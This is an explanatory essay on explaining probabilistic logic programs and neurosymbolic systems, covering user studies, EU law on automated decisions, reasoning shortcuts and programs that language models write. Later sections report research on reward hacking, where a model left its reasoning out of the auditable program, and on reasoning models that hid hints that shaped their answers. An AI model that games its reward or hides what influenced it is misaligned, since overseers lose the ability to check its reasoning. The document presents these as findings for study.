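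A fair test of an omission is whether restoring the missing part would change the reader's answer to their question. If it would, the omission distorts the explanation, even if the shorter version is easier to read. Because users have different questions, no fixed setting, such as a list of hidden predicates, can be right for all of them.

Showing a summary first and details on request seems promising, and Nyberg and Mascaro's team designed their interface along these lines. But in the experiment, participants who had the animated diagrams had to play the animations before they could continue. The results show that the details help people who look at them, but not how many people would look if they had the choice.

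### What a decisive study would measure

A study of probabilistic logic programs should test what people can do with an explanation, not how satisfied they are with it. For example, participants could see an explanation of Carl's 0.2448 probability of smoking, then predict how likely he is to smoke if Bob is calm. The correct answer is 0.024. Someone who relies on the best proof alone will probably say 0, and someone who subtracts the expected Shapley value of Bob's stress will say 0.13, so researchers could learn from the wrong answers how each explanation misleads. The study could use Mayne and colleagues' simulatability gain as the score, with people making the predictions instead of a language model.

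The other task would be to find a faulty rule. Suppose a programmer reverses the second smokers rule by mistake, so that people smoke if they *influence* a smoker. Ann's probability of smoking rises only from 0.8 to 0.816, too little to notice. Her new sufficient set, which consists of Bob's stress and her influence on him, also looks correct. A chain of inference would include the step that Ann smokes because she influences Bob and he smokes, which an attentive reader should recognize as wrong. If readers with the chain did not catch such errors more often than readers with the bare list, the main practical argument for showing the rules would be much weaker.

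The study would need a group that sees only the program and its answer, since some people may do just as well without an explanation. It would also need to mix correct programs with faulty ones, to detect explanations that make people suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. Using invented subjects, and two versions of each program with different right answers, would keep participants from relying on what they already know about topics such as smoking. Some of the programs should be large, because almost any explanation is adequate for a program with two rules and three people.

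## Whether a transparent program makes the whole system transparent

The methods described so far explain programs that people wrote, with probabilities that people chose or estimated. In many newer systems, a neural network supplies some of the facts, and in others a language model writes the program. A reader can still follow every step of a proof in such a system, but researchers disagree about how much of the system the reader then understands.

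### Readable by design or explained afterwards

Explainable AI, the field of making AI systems' outputs understandable, has two main approaches. One is to build models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees and logic programs. The other is to explain the outputs of a *black box*, a model too complicated to read, by applying a separate method afterwards. Shapley values for a neural network's inputs are a common example of these *post-hoc* explanations.

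Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because it could then replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the user generally can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also argued that black boxes, usually defended as more accurate, often have a negligible advantage when the data consist of meaningful items, such as a person's age and criminal record. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS does.

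People who can read a model don't necessarily notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people models that predict apartment prices. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at anticipating its predictions, but worse at noticing when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment.

Raw data are a harder problem, because even a short rule about the 4,000th pixel of a photograph means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepted that images need neural networks, and favoured networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. Another compromise is to use a network to recognise what is in the picture and a readable program to reason about it. This combination is called *neurosymbolic AI*, and probabilistic logic programs are one of its standard components.

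### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, how it had reached its result. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

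The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a convincing explanation that doesn't match the system is not acceptable. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

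By this standard, a printout of the smokers program would not be intelligible enough. A statement such as "Carl's probability of smoking would fall from 0.2448 to 0.024 if Bob were not stressed" is much closer to what the Court had in mind. The ruling doesn't require readable models, although an exact program makes such statements easy to compute and check. If a network had classified Bob as stressed from a recording of his voice, the principles "actually applied" would presumably include what the network did, which the program doesn't show.

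Under a separate right in the EU's AI Act of 2024, people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### Networks at the leaves of a proof

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds *neural predicates* to ProbLog. A neural predicate is a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. The standard example adds two handwritten digits:

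```
nn(digit_net, [X], N, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(X,N).
sum(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,N1), digit(Y,N2), Z is N1+N2.
```

The first line passes picture X to a network, which returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The second line is an ordinary rule. Suppose the network gives the first picture a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 4, and the second picture a 0.8 probability of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 4. The sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5 (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or 4 and 4 (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so the probability of a sum of 8 is 0.74.

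Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, write the general calculation as a sum over *concepts*, the things that the network is supposed to recognise. For an input $x$, a possible answer $y$ and rules $K$, it is, up to a normalising constant,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,c\text{ and }y\text{ satisfy }K}P(c\mid x).$$

This is the success probability from the first section, with the network's outputs in place of fixed numbers. The calculation uses only sums and products, so a training algorithm can calculate how each weight in the network affects the final answer. Developers can therefore train the network on pairs of pictures labelled only with their sum. Not having to label every digit is a large part of the method's appeal.

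The smokers program could use a network in the same way, with `nn(stress_net, [X]) :: stress(X)` in place of the two facts about stress. If the network returns 0.8 for both Ann and Bob, Carl's proofs and probabilities do not change, and the explanation is still faithful to the program's meaning. But a modeller could have said where the original 0.8 came from, while the network computes its 0.8 using perhaps millions of weights. One can add a post-hoc explanation of the network's output, but Rudin's objection then applies to that part of the system.

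The program can at least show which network outputs are worth checking. Given the sensitivities worked out earlier, an error of 0.2 in the network's output for Bob shifts Carl's probability by about 0.055, while the same error for Ann shifts it by only about 0.001.

Some neurosymbolic systems use the rules only during training. The *Semantic Loss*, for example, penalises outputs that are inconsistent with the rules, but the trained network predicts the answer directly, without using them. A proof of its answer would therefore be a post-hoc explanation, even though the rules are readable.

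In DeepProofLog, a more recent system, a network takes part in every step of the proof. Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, turn each *goal*, the list of conditions still to prove, into a vector of numbers. If $f(G,G')$ scores how well the next goal $G'$ fits the current goal $G$, the probability of taking that step is

$$p(G'\mid G)=\frac{e^{f(G,G')}}{\sum_{H}e^{f(G,H)}},$$

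where $H$ ranges over all the goals that one step could reach. The probability of a query is the total probability of the searches that succeed. This avoids the hard counting problem that overlapping proofs create, but it changes what the numbers mean. A probability of 0.7 now describes how often the prover would choose a step, and no longer how likely a fact is to be true. The prover can also learn to abandon a search early, so a query with a valid proof may still get a low probability. Readers can check that each step follows from a rule, but the reason for the prover's preference is hidden in the vectors.

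### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network that learns only from final answers may never learn the intended meanings of its concepts. When a system gets the answers right by assigning the wrong concepts to its inputs, Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network outputs "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, the car will still stop, but the system's explanation will include a red light that isn't there. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

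The smallest clear case is XOR, the rule that two binary digits differ. The inputs are pictures of handwritten zeros and ones, and the program is:

```
differ(X,Y) :- one(X), not one(Y).
differ(X,Y) :- not one(X), one(Y).
```

A single network reads both pictures and supplies the probability of `one`. If it learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the answers stay the same:

| True digits | Network's reading | True digits differ? | Network's digits differ? |
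|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | No |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | No |

In symbols, $(1-a)\oplus(1-b)=a\oplus b$. For a picture of 1 followed by a picture of 0, the system proves that the digits differ because the first is not a one and the second is. The proof is a valid use of the second rule and reaches the right conclusion, but both of its statements about the pictures are wrong. More training data of the same kind cannot help, because the correct and swapped readings give the same answer for every possible pair.

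In a sense, the proof describes the system accurately, because the network did put the second picture in the class that the program calls "one". But readers take "one" in its ordinary meaning, and nothing in the training forced the network's class to match that meaning.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a system 20 times. It learned to give the right answers in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it had swapped the digits. This is about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

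Ideally, a system in this position would express its uncertainty about two different digits by giving the readings "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. DeepProbLog normally can't do this because it treats the two network outputs as independent. If each picture is a one with probability 0.5, all four combinations have probability 0.25, so the digits are as likely to be the same as different. The system can get the right answer only by being confident about the individual digits, even when it has them backwards.

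As van Krieken and colleagues point out, a modeller can get round this by adding probabilistic facts to the program. For XOR, one could rename the network's two classes "a" and "b" and leave open which is which:

```
0.5::swapped.
one(X) :- class_a(X), not swapped.
one(X) :- class_b(X), swapped.
```

If the network puts the first picture in class a and the second in class b, the program assigns a probability of 1 to their digits being different, but only 0.5 to each picture being a one. The training data justify exactly these probabilities. Van Krieken and colleagues reached the same result differently, using a network that gives one probability to each pair of digits and a training objective that favours spreading the probability evenly over the pairs that fit the answer.

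### Finding and removing shortcuts

Correct answers cannot reveal a shortcut, so *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines the rules before anyone trains a network. Its method searches for every assignment of concepts that satisfies the same constraints as the intended one.

In one task the system is given only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two determine the digits 0 and 1, but the last two don't determine 2, 3 and 4. A network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. It could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Both shortcuts give two different digits the same value, so requiring every digit to have a different value rules them out.

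When the method finds shortcuts, it can repair the task by fixing the meaning of one network output at a time. The results varied widely:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a name | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
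| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Repair failed |

The search stopped at 10,000, so the true counts for driving may be higher. But Takemura and colleagues derived the driving constraints from only a handful of made-up samples, and a full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts. Even so, repairing the first driving task required fixing all 21 outputs, so the rules no longer played a part in determining what any of them meant.

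Each search took about half a second or less, but the problem is coNP-complete, so the search will probably be too slow for some larger programs. Checking only swaps of two digits can miss other replacements that satisfy the rule. For example, if three outputs must each be one more than the last, counting in a circle from 0 to 2, no swap of two digits satisfies the rule, but replacing 0, 1, 2 with 1, 2, 0 does.

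A few labelled examples can greatly improve how well a network recognises concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave DeepProbLog one labelled example of each concept. They measured recognition by the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most instances of a concept and rarely reports it wrongly. The average score rose from 4% to 96% on the sums of even or odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task about the shapes and colours of figures.

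Their method turns each picture into a point $z$ and each concept $c$ into a *prototype* $m_c$, the average of its labelled examples. The closer the picture is to a prototype, the more probable the concept:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\lVert z-m_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

Each training step therefore depends on both which labelled example a picture resembles and whether the answer satisfies the rules. An ordinary network with the same few labels can forget them while it learns from thousands of unlabelled pictures. The theoretical analysis assumes that pictures of the same concept form a cluster, which is more likely to hold for digits than for pedestrians in traffic. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on real driving images.

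*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) demonstrates another way rules can go wrong. Their network has no labelled examples of the digit 6, only the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down picture, and so learn nothing about sixes. Takemura and Inoue connect each network output directly to one statement in the program, so that when a rule is broken, training corrects the output responsible. In their experiments, this significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut.

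Another option is to start with a network that has already learned the concepts. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026), a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, names the objects in a picture, and a circuit compiled from the rules works out the answer. For example, the model reads two rows of digits as 640 and 280, and the circuit adds them to get 920. The researchers also trained vision-language models on pictures with few objects to give the final answer directly. These models did well on similar pictures but failed when there were more objects, although the rule was the same. The version with the circuit was consistently more accurate on pictures with more objects.

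This design removes the main cause of shortcuts, because the recogniser isn't trained on the final answer, but it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. If the recogniser reads 640 as 540, the circuit will return 820, with a valid derivation from the misread number.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write the rules as well as the facts. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into a program, and a *solver*, such as ProbLog, runs it.

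In an early test of this approach, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) used *QUITE*, a set of questions about probabilities in fields such as medicine and car insurance. They trained a small language model to translate each description, with its observations and question, into ProbLog. The resulting programs gave the correct probability for 54.5% of the questions, compared with 37.1% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step in prose. These models are now long out of date, but the kinds of error are still instructive. Of the translations, 28.6% gave no valid answer, which at least showed the user that something had gone wrong. Another 16.9% ran normally but returned a wrong number, or nearly a quarter of those that produced an answer. When the model received a correct translation of the description and had to translate only the observations and the question, it got 87.3% right, so most of the errors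 came from translating the description.

A wrong translation can be hard to spot. Suppose a text says that Ann and Bob are each stressed with probability 0.8, and the model writes a single fact, `0.8::stress`, for both of them. Carl's probability of smoking is then 0.24 instead of 0.2448, and his best proof looks much the same as in the correct program. But Ann and Bob are now always stressed together. If the user asks what would happen without Bob's stress, the program gives Carl a zero probability of smoking, when the correct probability is 0.024. ProbLog computes both answers correctly from the program it is given, but it can't detect the mistranslation because it has no access to the original text.

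Even a correct program may contain very little of the reasoning. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to solve school mathematics problems with Prolog. Imagine that someone has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. The model could write either of these programs:

```
% Program 1
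solve(X) :- {X = 36 - 7}.

% Program 2
boxes(3).  per_box(12).  given_away(7).
solve(X) :- boxes(B), per_box(P), given_away(G), {X = B*P - G}.
```

Both programs return 29. In the first, the model has already multiplied 3 by 12 in prose, so Prolog performs only the subtraction. The second contains the whole calculation, so a reader can compare each number with the problem.

The most accurate version of the model solved 89.87% of the test problems, but only 1.60% of its programs passed a basic check of their structure. It had reasoned in prose and left only the last step to Prolog. The version with the best-structured programs passed the check 94.67% of the time but solved only 66.93% of the problems. Mellgren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and *auditability*, or how easily someone can check the reasoning. They attribute it to *reward hacking*, in which a model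 earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The reward for a correct answer was the same whether the model reasoned in prose or in Prolog.

The trade-off may be smaller than these two extremes suggest. A version instructed to review its own reasoning, and given extra rewards for well-structured programs, solved 87.73% of the 375 problems, only eight fewer than the more accurate extreme, and 91.47% of its programs passed the check. But a program needs only one predicate of its own and one arithmetic constraint to pass, so it could still leave out some of the reasoning.

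The cause is much the same as with reasoning shortcuts. Training that rewards only the final answer does not require a system to use its concepts or its program as people expect.

### Whether prose explanations are any better

Language models can also explain their answers in prose, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably showed how they reach their answers, there would be less need for a program.

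In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR reported more encouraging results with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always revealed that the model was using the hint.

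Mayne and colleagues applied their simulatability gain to 18 models. The explanations improved an observer's predictions by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible, but 5% to 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading.

These results are compatible because a model's explanation of a medical decision may correctly name the symptoms that mattered, and so help to predict its other decisions, but omit that the user had hinted at the answer. On this evidence, prose explanations are informative on average but too unreliable to establish why a model gave a particular answer.

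### What a solver can guarantee

A derivation from a correct solver guarantees that the conclusion follows from the program. If inference is exact, it also guarantees the probability. This holds regardless of who wrote the program or why, and anyone can confirm it by running the program again. A prose explanation has no such guarantee, since a fluent paragraph can skip a step or contradict itself without anyone noticing.

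The guarantee doesn't cover what goes into the program. The facts may be false, as when a network confuses zeros and ones, and a rule may be false or run from effect to cause. The translation may also change the user's question, so that the solver correctly answers a different one.

A derivation also doesn't show why a language model wrote this particular program. A hint could lead the model to an answer, and the model could then write a program that produces it. The derivation would still be a valid argument for the answer, but it would not be faithful to the whole system because it omits the hint.

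Each of these gaps needs its own check. A few labelled pictures will show whether a network has the right concepts. Someone who knows the subject can review the rules, and a second, independent translation of the text may expose a mistake in the first. To detect hidden influences such as hints, one has to change the input and see whether the model writes a different program.

The derivation lets people object to a specific statement. Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan, and the derivation includes the statement that the applicant missed two payments last year. An applicant who missed none can dispute that statement, and the lender can correct it and rerun the program to see whether the refusal still follows. If the lender instead corrects a language model's prose explanation, the decision may stay the same because the missed payments were never the real reason.
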